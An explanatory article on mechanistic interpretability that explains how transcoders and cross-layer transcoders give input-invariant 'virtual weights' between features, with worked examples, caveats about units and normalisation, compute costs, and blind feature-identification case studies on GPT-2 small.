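# Input-invariant weights between transcoder features and global circuit analysis

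## Background on features, transcoders and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. People design a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the weights, the (often billions of) numbers that determine what the network does, without producing an explanation of them. Researchers mostly look for features, which are internal signals that match recognisable concepts, and circuits, which are the connections through which some features raise or lower others. A transcoder helps find both in a language model. It is a second network that imitates one of the model's layers using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active on any given word. With transcoders for several layers, a researcher can multiply an earlier unit's output vector by a later unit's input vector to get a single number for the connection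 between them. This number depends only on trained weights, so it is the same whatever text the model is processing. It is much less clear how well such numbers describe the model's behaviour.

### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. It first looks up each token's embedding, a vector learned in training. This embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, so whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels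 it.

Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes an attention pattern, which is a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and then adds to the stream a weighted sum of what it read there, after a linear transformation. Elhage and colleagues separate the computation of the pattern (the query-key or QK circuit) from the copying (the output-value or OV circuit). For a given pattern the copying is entirely linear, which later methods rely on. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the whole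 layer as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

where $l$ is the layer, $t$ the token position and $h$ runs over the attention heads. After the last layer an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these into probabilities. Most transformers also normalise the stream before each part reads it, dividing it by a measure of its own size, and that divisor differs from input to input.

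The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model there are about 100 upstream neurons for every stream dimension.

### Neurons and superposition

Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them less suitable as the units of a circuit diagram than they first appear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2023) on Pythia, a family of open research models. Neurons in the early layers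 responded to particular compound words but also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound word, no single neuron distinguished it cleanly from the other token combinations, but the sum of three neurons did so almost perfectly.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but it can fit many more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks. Each network was trained to compress a list of artificial concept values $x$ into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and to recover them as $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five concepts and two dimensions, when every concept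 was usually active, the network represented the two most important concepts at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

Two concepts can share one dimension with few errors if they are rarely active together. The dimension stores the difference of their values, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where both values are non-negative. Then $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ whenever $f_2$ is zero, and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$ whenever $f_1$ is zero. Errors occur only when both are active, which happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs if each is active independently with probability $p$. Shi and colleagues note that as the concepts become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all the variance of both, whereas no linear readout recovers more than half. The errors when both are active are a form of interference, and storing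 more concepts than dimensions also affects the weights between features.

Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. A network could keep all its feature directions at right angles and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions were rotated relative to the neuron axes. Either way, neurons are the wrong basis for analysis, and researchers need a method for finding better directions.

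### Sparse autoencoders, and where they fall short for circuits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce a model's activations at a chosen point. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c$$

with $\sigma$ a function such as ReLU. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ while penalising or capping the activity in $z$, so that a few entries of $z$ must account for each activation. Researchers usually call the hidden units features. Each has a direction (a column of $D$) and an activation (its entry in $z$), and many of them match concepts that a person can name. These dictionaries can be very large: Shi and colleagues cite one with 16 million units for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. Neither number is a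 count of the concepts in the model, since training can split one concept across several units.

An SAE describes the state of the model at one point. A circuit also needs the steps between states, and most of those run through MLPs. Suppose $z$ is the activation of a feature before an MLP, $y$ the MLP's output, and $z'$ the activation of a feature after it. A standard estimate of the earlier feature's contribution is

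$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The difficulty is in the last factor. Suppose the earlier feature raises the input of a single ReLU neuron by 2. If the rest of the text has left that input at 1, the neuron's output also rises by 2, but if it has left the input at −5, the output stays at zero and the feature has no effect through that neuron. An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own threshold, so the strength of the link changes with every input. Dunefsky and colleagues add that averaging over many inputs does not solve the problem, because the average doesn't show how much the link matters on any one of them. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), a study of vision transformers, points out that a dataset-wide view also takes a lot of computation, because it requires attributions across the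 whole dataset.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, with a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues,

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1.$$

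The first term penalizes inaccurate outputs. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda_1$ that the researcher picks. Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and determines how strongly the feature activates. It also has a decoder vector, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The transcoder scales the decoder vector by the activation and adds it to the output.

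When transcoders replace the MLPs, the MLP nonlinearity is inside individual features rather than between them. Each feature adds its output to the residual stream, so, ignoring normalisation, its direct contribution to a later feature at the same token is its activation on that input times a fixed number.

It is unsettled whether transcoders perform as well as SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. On three models, their transcoders matched or beat SAEs at the same sparsity, but they had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both. Gemma Scope, which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that transcoders did worse than SAEs on six layers of the 2-billion-parameter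 model, and lists tuning among the possible reasons. The main argument for transcoders is therefore the circuit analysis they permit.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea across depth. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}a^{\ell'}$$

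where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ the feature activations there, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output from all features at or before it. JumpReLU outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. The loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

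Here $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty approximates the number of active features.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are used to reduce repetition among features. Models often strengthen the same signal over several layers, and separate transcoders learn a new copy of the feature at each one. On an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven successive Copenhagen features with per-layer transcoders, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it no longer has the causal structure of the model it describes. If the model does build up the signal step by step, the CLT hides that process.

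### Attribution graphs

Replacing a model's MLPs with transcoder features gives a replacement model. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy prompts from this test by keeping only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model is too inaccurate for studying particular behaviours, so they build a corrected version for each prompt and draw an attribution graph from it.

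The nodes of the graph are the prompt's token embeddings, the features active at each position, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes, which hold what the CLT did not reconstruct at each layer and position. Adding the errors back makes the corrected model's output match the original exactly on that prompt. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt, so the only nonlinearities left are the features' thresholds. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over every linear route between them, both directly along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. A target's input, before its threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune them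 to the nodes and edges that most influence the output.

For a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, the pruned graph has two main routes. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from his name to basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". Suppressing either group of features in the real model changed the answer substantially but had little effect on the other group, as the graph predicts. More broadly, the graph influence between pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature.

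Freezing attention still leaves a serious gap. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, read a passage that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the answer "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the attention heads picked out that token, which is the interesting part. Error nodes can be as serious a problem. On an obfuscated request for malware, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

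### What one prompt leaves open

Even an accurate graph covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate away from it. Dunefsky and colleagues had earlier illustrated the same problem with SAE circuits. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. On other texts, a feature for English surnames might activate the later feature just as well, or the Polish-surname feature might be active while the later feature stays off. The experiment tests neither possibility, so it supports no general claim about what the later feature responds to.

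Other results suggest that this is a practical problem as well as a logical one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature active on all of them, so a graph for any one prompt shows only part of how the model produces the word. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Haiku, features for known names suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model answers a question rather than declining can depend on a feature that the graph omits because it was suppressed.

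Computing graphs for more prompts still covers only the prompts someone thought to try. Connections that hold for every input would let a researcher list everything that could drive a feature, including inputs nobody has tested.

### From vision circuits to transcoders

Mechanistic interpretability researchers originally planned to read connections from a network's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern field to work on image classifiers in the online journal *Distill*, particularly the "Circuits" programme that Olah and colleagues began in 2020. In that programme, a circuit was a set of directions in the network's activations together with the weights between them, so its definition did not depend on any particular image.

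Transformers made weight-based circuit analysis harder because attention patterns change with the input. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended this approach to small attention-only models, but they reported much less success with MLP layers. Later researchers often used "circuit" more loosely, to mean any part of a network identified by experiments on a given task. Two groups had suggested something like transcoders in passing before Dunefsky and colleagues developed them in 2024. Dunefsky and colleagues said their main motivation was input-invariant analysis through MLPs. Ge and colleagues used transcoders for similar purposes the same year.

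Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper followed in March 2025, with CLTs of up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most of it concerns graphs for single prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call interpretable connections that hold globally the "North Star" of circuit research and say that their own graphs fall short of it. They also examined the prompt-independent weights, which made good sense for two-digit addition but were mostly hard to understand elsewhere.

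## How the fixed weight between two features is calculated

The weight is found by writing a later feature's input as a sum and picking out one term. Dunefsky and colleagues derive it for transcoders trained separately on each layer. A target feature $t$ with encoder vector $e_t$ and encoder bias $b_t$ has activation $a_t = \text{ReLU}(e_t \cdot x + b_t)$ at a given token, where $x$ is the residual stream just before the target's MLP. The derivation assumes that the target is active, so the ReLU passes its input through unchanged. It also leaves out the bias and, for now, normalisation, which reduces the expression to $e_t \cdot x$.

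Because the stream is a running sum, $e_t \cdot x$ splits into one inner product for the embedding and one for each earlier layer's output. An earlier MLP contributes exactly $e_t \cdot \text{MLP}(x')$, with $x'$ its own input. Dunefsky and colleagues then replace the MLP's output with the transcoder's, which is a sum of decoder vectors $d_s$ scaled by the activations $a_s$ (plus a constant):

$$e_t \cdot \sum_s a_s d_s = \sum_s a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

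Each source feature $s$ therefore contributes $a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$ to the target's input. The activation $a_s$ varies with the text, but the inner product $d_s \cdot e_t$, called the virtual weight, depends only on trained weights. If the source's activation goes up by 1, the target's input changes by the virtual weight.

A transcoder only approximates the MLP it replaces. Attribution graphs make the sum exact for a single input by keeping the errors as separate terms, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same for a diffusion model. The error terms don't come from features, so no virtual weight describes their contribution to the sum.

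The same step works along a chain of features. Suppose $s$ feeds an intermediate feature $m$, which feeds $t$, all at the same token. If $m$ is active, the part of $t$'s input that comes from $s$ through $m$ is $a_s$ times the weight from $s$ to $m$ times the weight from $m$ to $t$. If $m$ is inactive, this part is zero, however large the weights are.

### The version for cross-layer transcoders

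A feature in a CLT has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to, and the target receives whatever the source has written by the time the target reads. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight as

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the source and the target read. The sum includes the source's own layer, because a feature reads the input of that layer's MLP and writes to its output. It excludes the target's layer, because the target reads before that layer's MLP has added anything.

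As an example, take a source at layer 1 in a model whose stream has only three dimensions. Its decoders are $(1, 0, 2)$ for layer 1, $(0, 1, -1)$ for layer 2 and $(5, 5, 5)$ for layer 3. A target at layer 3 has encoder $(0.5, 1, 0.5)$. The third decoder comes too late to affect it. The other two add up to $(1, 1, 1)$, so

$$V_{st} = 1 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.$$

When the source's activation is 3, it contributes $3 \times 2 = 6$ to the target's input. Including the third decoder in the sum by mistake would give a weight of 12. The weight also depends on where the target reads. A layer-2 target with the same encoder would receive only the first decoder, which gives a weight of 1.5. Per-layer transcoders avoid this complication because each source has a single decoder.

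The fixed weight $V_{st}$ also appears in the edges of an attribution graph. The direct path along the residual stream does not change the source feature's decoder vectors, so it contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the edge, where $a_s$ is the source feature's activation. Paths through attention heads contribute the rest.

Papers use the term "virtual weight" inconsistently. Ameisen and colleagues also use it for the total coefficient on a given prompt, including attention routes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it only in that sense, for the derivative of the target's input with respect to the source's activation when all nonlinearities are frozen at their values on one prompt. Unlike $V_{st}$, this value can change from prompt to prompt.

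### The units are arbitrary

A transcoder's output does not determine the scale of a feature's activation. In the example, doubling the source's encoder vector and bias (and its threshold, if it has one) raises its activation from 3 to 6. If all its decoders are then halved, the source writes the same vectors to the stream and still contributes 6 to the target, but the virtual weight falls from 2 to 1.

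The target's units are just as arbitrary. In general, if one multiplies the source's activation by $\alpha$ and the target's by $\beta$, and adjusts their decoders to compensate, the weight becomes

$$V'_{st} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,V_{st}.$$

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, any such change preserves the sign of a weight. It also preserves the relative size of the contributions that different sources make to one target on a given token, but not the relative size of their raw weights. Suppose another source has a weight of 5 into the same target but a typical activation of 0.4. It typically contributes 2, against 6 from the source in the example, yet it comes first in a list sorted by raw weight. A list of the targets that one source affects most has the same problem, because each target's input has its own units.

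Training sets the scale of each feature's activations, but not necessarily in a way that makes features comparable. Dunefsky and colleagues use a loss that penalises only the activations. A transcoder can reduce that penalty without changing its output by making its activations smaller and its decoders proportionally larger, so the final scale may depend on incidental matters such as how long training ran. The CLT penalty of Ameisen and colleagues avoids this because it depends on the activation multiplied by the length of the feature's concatenated decoders, and this product stays the same when one shrinks and the other grows by the same factor.

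The CLT penalty also suggests normalising the features by rescaling each one so that its decoder has length 1. The activation then measures the size of the vector the feature adds to the stream. A CLT feature has several decoders, so the natural vector to rescale is their concatenation, although its length includes decoders that come too late to affect some targets. With per-layer transcoders, a researcher can also scale the encoders to length 1. The weight is then the cosine of the angle between the source's decoder and the target's encoder, so it lies between −1 and 1.

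Normalising in this way makes weights comparable as directions, but their ranking can still mislead about influence, because a feature with a unit decoder may typically fire at 50 or at 0.5. Ranking typical contributions requires typical activations, which come from running the model on data. Multiplying each weight by the source's average activation makes the result independent of the source's units, which is one advantage of the corrections that use activation statistics.

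Some corrections leave the ranking of weights dependent on the units of feature activation, unless something else has fixed those units. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, for example, applies the CLT formula to vision transformers and multiplies each weight by the fraction of the data on which both features are active. Rescaling a feature so that its activations double changes the weight but not this fraction.

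### What stays the same from input to input

Only the coefficient is invariant. The table continues the example with a target that has a ReLU and a bias of −4. The column for the rest of the stream covers everything else that reaches the target: other features, attention, the embedding, and reconstruction errors.

| Input | Source activation | Weight | Source's contribution | Rest of the stream | Bias | Total | Target activation |
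|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 | −3 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | −4 | 3 | 3 |

A weight of 2 means that each unit of source activation adds 2 to the target's input by the direct route. The weight alone doesn't determine whether the target fires. On input B, the source is as active as on input A, but the target stays off because other parts of the stream lower its input. On input C, the target fires even though the source is inactive.

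A source's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing it. On input A the source contributes 6, and removing it would lower the total from 1 to −5. The target's activation would fall only from 1 to 0, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Many transcoders use a JumpReLU, which keeps a feature at 0 unless its pre-activation exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the target in the table would be off on input A as well, and a small extra contribution from any source could switch it from 0 to something above 1.5. Thresholds and encoder biases are fixed like the weights, but each belongs to a single feature rather than a pair. A transcoder's decoder bias also adds a constant to each later target, equal to the inner product of that bias with the target's encoder vector. How hard a target is to activate depends on these constants as well as its incoming weights.

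The invariance of $V_{st}$ across prompts also holds only for a given replacement model. Another training run may produce different features with different weights between them, so the weights need not be the same across all reasonable descriptions of the original model.

### The normalisation denominator

Normalisation complicates the claim that the coefficient is fixed. Part of the operation is harmless. Subtracting the mean and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain are both linear, so a researcher can build them into the encoder vector before taking the inner product. The division by the stream's size is the difficult part, because that size depends on everything in the stream at that token. If the divisor is $n$, the target's input is

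$$h_t = b_t + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_s a_s V_{st} + \text{rest of the stream}\Big).$$

On a given token, the effective coefficient is $V_{st}/n$. The table above assumed $n = 1$. If $n$ were 2 on input A, the source's contribution would fall to 3 and the total would be $(6 - 1)/2 - 4 = -1.5$, so the target would be off. The bias is not divided by $n$, so a larger stream shrinks every contribution but does not change the threshold their sum must exceed.

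Within a single token, all direct contributions to one target share the same divisor, so omitting it doesn't change their order or ratios. Comparisons across tokens, or between targets at different layers, are less reliable without it. Averaging activation times weight over a dataset counts tokens with a large divisor too heavily unless each contribution is divided by its divisor first.

Dunefsky and colleagues treat normalisation as multiplication by a constant, citing earlier theoretical and empirical work that suggests this is reasonable. They estimate the constant by comparing the length of the activation vector before and after normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues freeze each divisor at its value on the prompt. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a research post, likewise takes the divisors from the original model, so its replacement model cannot run without the original.

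Freezing the divisor makes the decomposition of an activation exact, but it is less suitable for predicting the effects of a change. Removing a feature changes the size of the stream, which changes the real divisor but not the frozen one. Ameisen and colleagues compared the effects of perturbations in their corrected per-prompt model with those in the original model. One layer after the perturbation, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies compounded over further layers. The sizes of the effects could be much less accurate than their directions. The researchers suspect that this is because the frozen divisors do not respond to the perturbation, but they do not report a test of this.

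A model trained without normalisation doesn't have this problem. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a one-layer transformer without normalisation, so every path is a fixed product of matrices. Commercial models and most open ones do use normalisation, so their "input-invariant" weights are fixed only up to a positive factor that changes from token to token.

### Computing the weights at scale

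The 30 million features of the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku make

$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000 \times 29{,}999{,}999}{2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{14}$$

pairs. The number of weights is a little lower, because features in the same layer do not feed each other. At two bytes each, a complete table would still take up about 900 terabytes.

Very little of the information in that table would be independent. The weights between two layers form a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each source, and this matrix is the product of two much smaller ones, the later layer's encoders and the earlier layer's decoders. The tiny model has 2.9 million parameters and a stream of 256 dimensions. Writing out every virtual weight among its tokens, positions, 4,096 transcoder features and output logits produces about 331 million numbers, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

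The practical alternative is to store the encoders and decoders and compute a row of weights, from all earlier features to one target, when needed. This takes one multiplication of the target's encoder vector with the earlier decoders. With 30 million features, a row holds at most 30 million numbers, or about 60 megabytes at two bytes each. A column, which holds the weights from one source to all later targets, can be computed the same way. The computation is larger for CLTs because each feature has, on average, about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers.

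Another option is to restrict the set of features. On an average token, 235 features of Haiku's largest CLT are active, so only about 27,500 pairs could matter. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues published a browsable set of weights among 2,931 features of their 18-layer model, which form about 4.3 million pairs.

Training on virtual weights also requires computing a very large number of them. In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, the model has only six layers and each dictionary has 4,096 features, yet every pair of dictionaries needs a matrix of about 17 million weights. The number of these matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. In a comment on the post, its author proposes computing only the weights between features that are active on the current token. The sparse model would then need an ordinary pass through the dictionaries to identify those features.

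The best-documented open tool, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), also takes the restricted approach, but it computes direct effects on a given prompt rather than fixed weights. The library implements the attribution-graph method for models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each target on a prompt, it runs one backward pass from the target's input, blocking the gradient at every nonlinearity and at earlier MLP outputs. This gives the direct effect of every earlier node on that target. Because transcoders are often much larger than the model they describe, the library keeps the decoders on disk until it needs them.

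The results are attributions among the features active on one prompt, not fixed weights. Memory is still a constraint because the number of active features grows with the length of the prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the tool, limits attribution to the 7,500 most influential features because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. The same number is the default in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the package page for a fork of the library. That page lists attribution, visualisation and intervention as the tool's functions, but no command for computing fixed weights.

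A researcher who wants the fixed weights can still compute them from the same files. The package page lists two open CLTs for Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter model, one with 426,000 features and one with 2.5 million. The smaller has about 90 billion feature pairs and the larger about 3 trillion, so it is still sensible to compute the weights row by row. Dividing a graph edge by the source feature's activation does not give the fixed weight, because the result still includes that prompt's divisor and any attention routes between the two features.

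## Reading a feature from its links to input tokens and output words

A weight between two features is hard to interpret without knowing what either feature responds to. Weights between a feature and tokens are easier to interpret because people can already read the tokens. A researcher can compute the fixed weights from every input token to a feature, or from a feature to every output token, and look at the tokens with the largest weights.

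### Two lists of tokens

On the input side, let $w_v$ be the embedding of token $v$ and $e_t$ the encoder vector of feature $t$. Dunefsky and colleagues call the list of direct weights from all tokens to the feature its de-embedding:

$$\text{de-embedding}(t) = W_E^{T} e_t, \qquad \text{with one entry } w_v \cdot e_t \text{ for each token } v.$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, with one column per token. Each entry of the product is a virtual weight that uses a token's embedding instead of the source feature's decoder vector. A token that is present always adds its full embedding to the residual stream, so the entry is the token's direct contribution to the feature's input, apart from normalisation.

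The corresponding calculation on the output side is direct logit attribution. If $u_v$ is the column of the unembedding matrix $W_U$ for token $v$, and $d_s$ is the decoder vector of feature $s$, then

$$\text{logit weights}(s) = W_U^{T} d_s, \qquad \text{with one entry } u_v \cdot d_s \text{ for each token } v.$$

Multiplying an entry by the activation gives the feature's direct effect on that token's logit, again apart from normalisation. For a CLT feature, $d_s$ is the sum of all its decoder vectors, because the unembedding comes after the last layer. Only differences between entries affect the model's predictions, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

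Both calculations take little compute, and the output-side one is now routine. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* shows the tokens whose logits each feature raises and lowers most, alongside the inputs that most activate the feature. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the same projection for attention heads, neurons and SAE features, and notes that this method assumes the unembedding matrix can decode intermediate states, not only the final one.

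In a de-embedding of one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens from a vocabulary of over 50,000 were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. That label is a little narrow, since "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one, but the theme is clear without looking at any text that activates the feature.

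Features in later layers often need two steps. A researcher finds the first-layer features with the largest fixed weights into the later feature, then reads their de-embeddings. The same approach works through an attention head, whose output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. The fixed part of the connection from source $s$ through the head to target $t$ is

$$d_s \cdot \big(W_{OV}^{T} e_t\big).$$

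On a given prompt, this number is multiplied by the source's activation and by the head's attention to the source's token. The weights between features do not give that attention, so this calculation shows what the head would pass on if it attended to the token.

### Identifying features without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues tested these readings in nine blind case studies. They picked random features from the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small (the ninth layer, because numbering starts at 0) and tried to work out what each responds to without looking at any text that activates it. They could use any fixed weights, as well as activations and attributions from prompts identified only by index number, with the tokens hidden. They hid the text mainly to avoid confirmation bias, since someone who has already seen the examples may notice only the connections that fit them.

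On 11 of 12,800 prompts, the activation of feature 355 exceeded 11. On one of these it reached 11.91 at token 37. An algorithm that follows the largest contributions backward traced this activation to that token and to earlier ones, including tokens 36, 35 and 31.

At token 37, two first-layer features contributed strongly, and the top tokens in their de-embeddings were all variants of a semicolon. A layer-6 feature at the same token also contributed, and its largest fixed weights from the first layer were from the same two features. At token 36, the top tokens in a contributing feature's de-embedding were years such as 1973 and 1967, and at token 31 the top token was an opening parenthesis. Token 35 required tracing a layer-6 feature back to two first-layer features with large fixed weights to it, one for name endings such as "kowski" and one for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins.

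The hidden text therefore seemed to contain an opening parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon. A second prompt gave a similar pattern, along with a feature whose de-embedding included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations, and confirmed this when they looked at the text.

Every step that assigned a meaning to a feature in this study used only a de-embedding or a fixed weight from the first layer. But the choice of prompts, token positions, attention heads and contributing features depended on running the model. Each transcoder has 24,576 features, so the eight layers before this one have almost 197,000, and the study does not show that the relevant few could be found from weights alone.

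The analysis also missed the comma that often comes before the year in such citations. The comma made little difference to the feature's activation, which was 12.5 on a short citation with the comma and 12.1 without it. When the researchers replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the comma still made little difference, but the activation fell by more than half, to about 4.9 in both cases.

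Most of the other studies were "restricted", meaning that the researchers could not use any prompt-specific information about first-layer features, although they could still use fixed weights from those features. First-layer features usually respond to single tokens, so a list of those active on a prompt can reveal much of its text. The appendix lists seven of nine studies as restricted, while the main text lists six of eight.

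| Feature | Restricted? | Guess | What the text showed | Outcome given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | No | Semicolons in citations | The same | Success |
| 235 | No | Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 1447 | Yes | The token "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | Yes | "Said" or "told" in an interview | The same | Success |
| 4911 | Yes | "Though" or "although" opening a clause | The same | Success |
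| 6414 | Yes | Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic | The same | Success |
| 2725 | Yes | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | The same, in general text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Yes | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A broader local-context feature | Failure |
| 9030 | Yes | Biology as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

Four of the seven restricted studies succeeded outright, which is better than one would expect if the fixed weights were mostly noise. The evidence is still rough, because the researchers graded their own guesses on a few features, and one of the successes was a correct prediction that a feature would be mostly uninterpretable.

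For feature 479, most of the contributions came from earlier tokens through attention heads. The fixed weights through one of those heads led to features for "spree" and "havoc", for "amounts", and for "massive". The researchers found these inconclusive. Their guess about feature 479, based on three prompts, matched many of its strongest activations but not the weaker ones. They report that connections through attention tended to be harder to interpret in the other studies too. The feature for "All" was much easier. Its largest contribution from the current token was 3.5, and nothing from earlier tokens contributed more than 0.23.

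A fixed link can suggest too broad a reading, as it did for feature 235. The layer-7 feature that contributed most to it had large weights from first-layer features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", which led to the guess about synonyms. But the top examples contained only forms of "caught", always as a participle. The feature's activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLPs, the values were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had therefore missed most of this grammatical distinction, and reading their weights could not have fully recovered it.

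### Predicting a later year

Besides the blind studies, which started from unknown features, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at a behaviour that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had analysed neuron by neuron in 2023. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a two-digit number greater than 37. Hanna and colleagues found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this. Dunefsky and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a transcoder attribution analysis of a single prompt. They also found that the important layer-10 features received their input largely through attention head 1 of layer 9.

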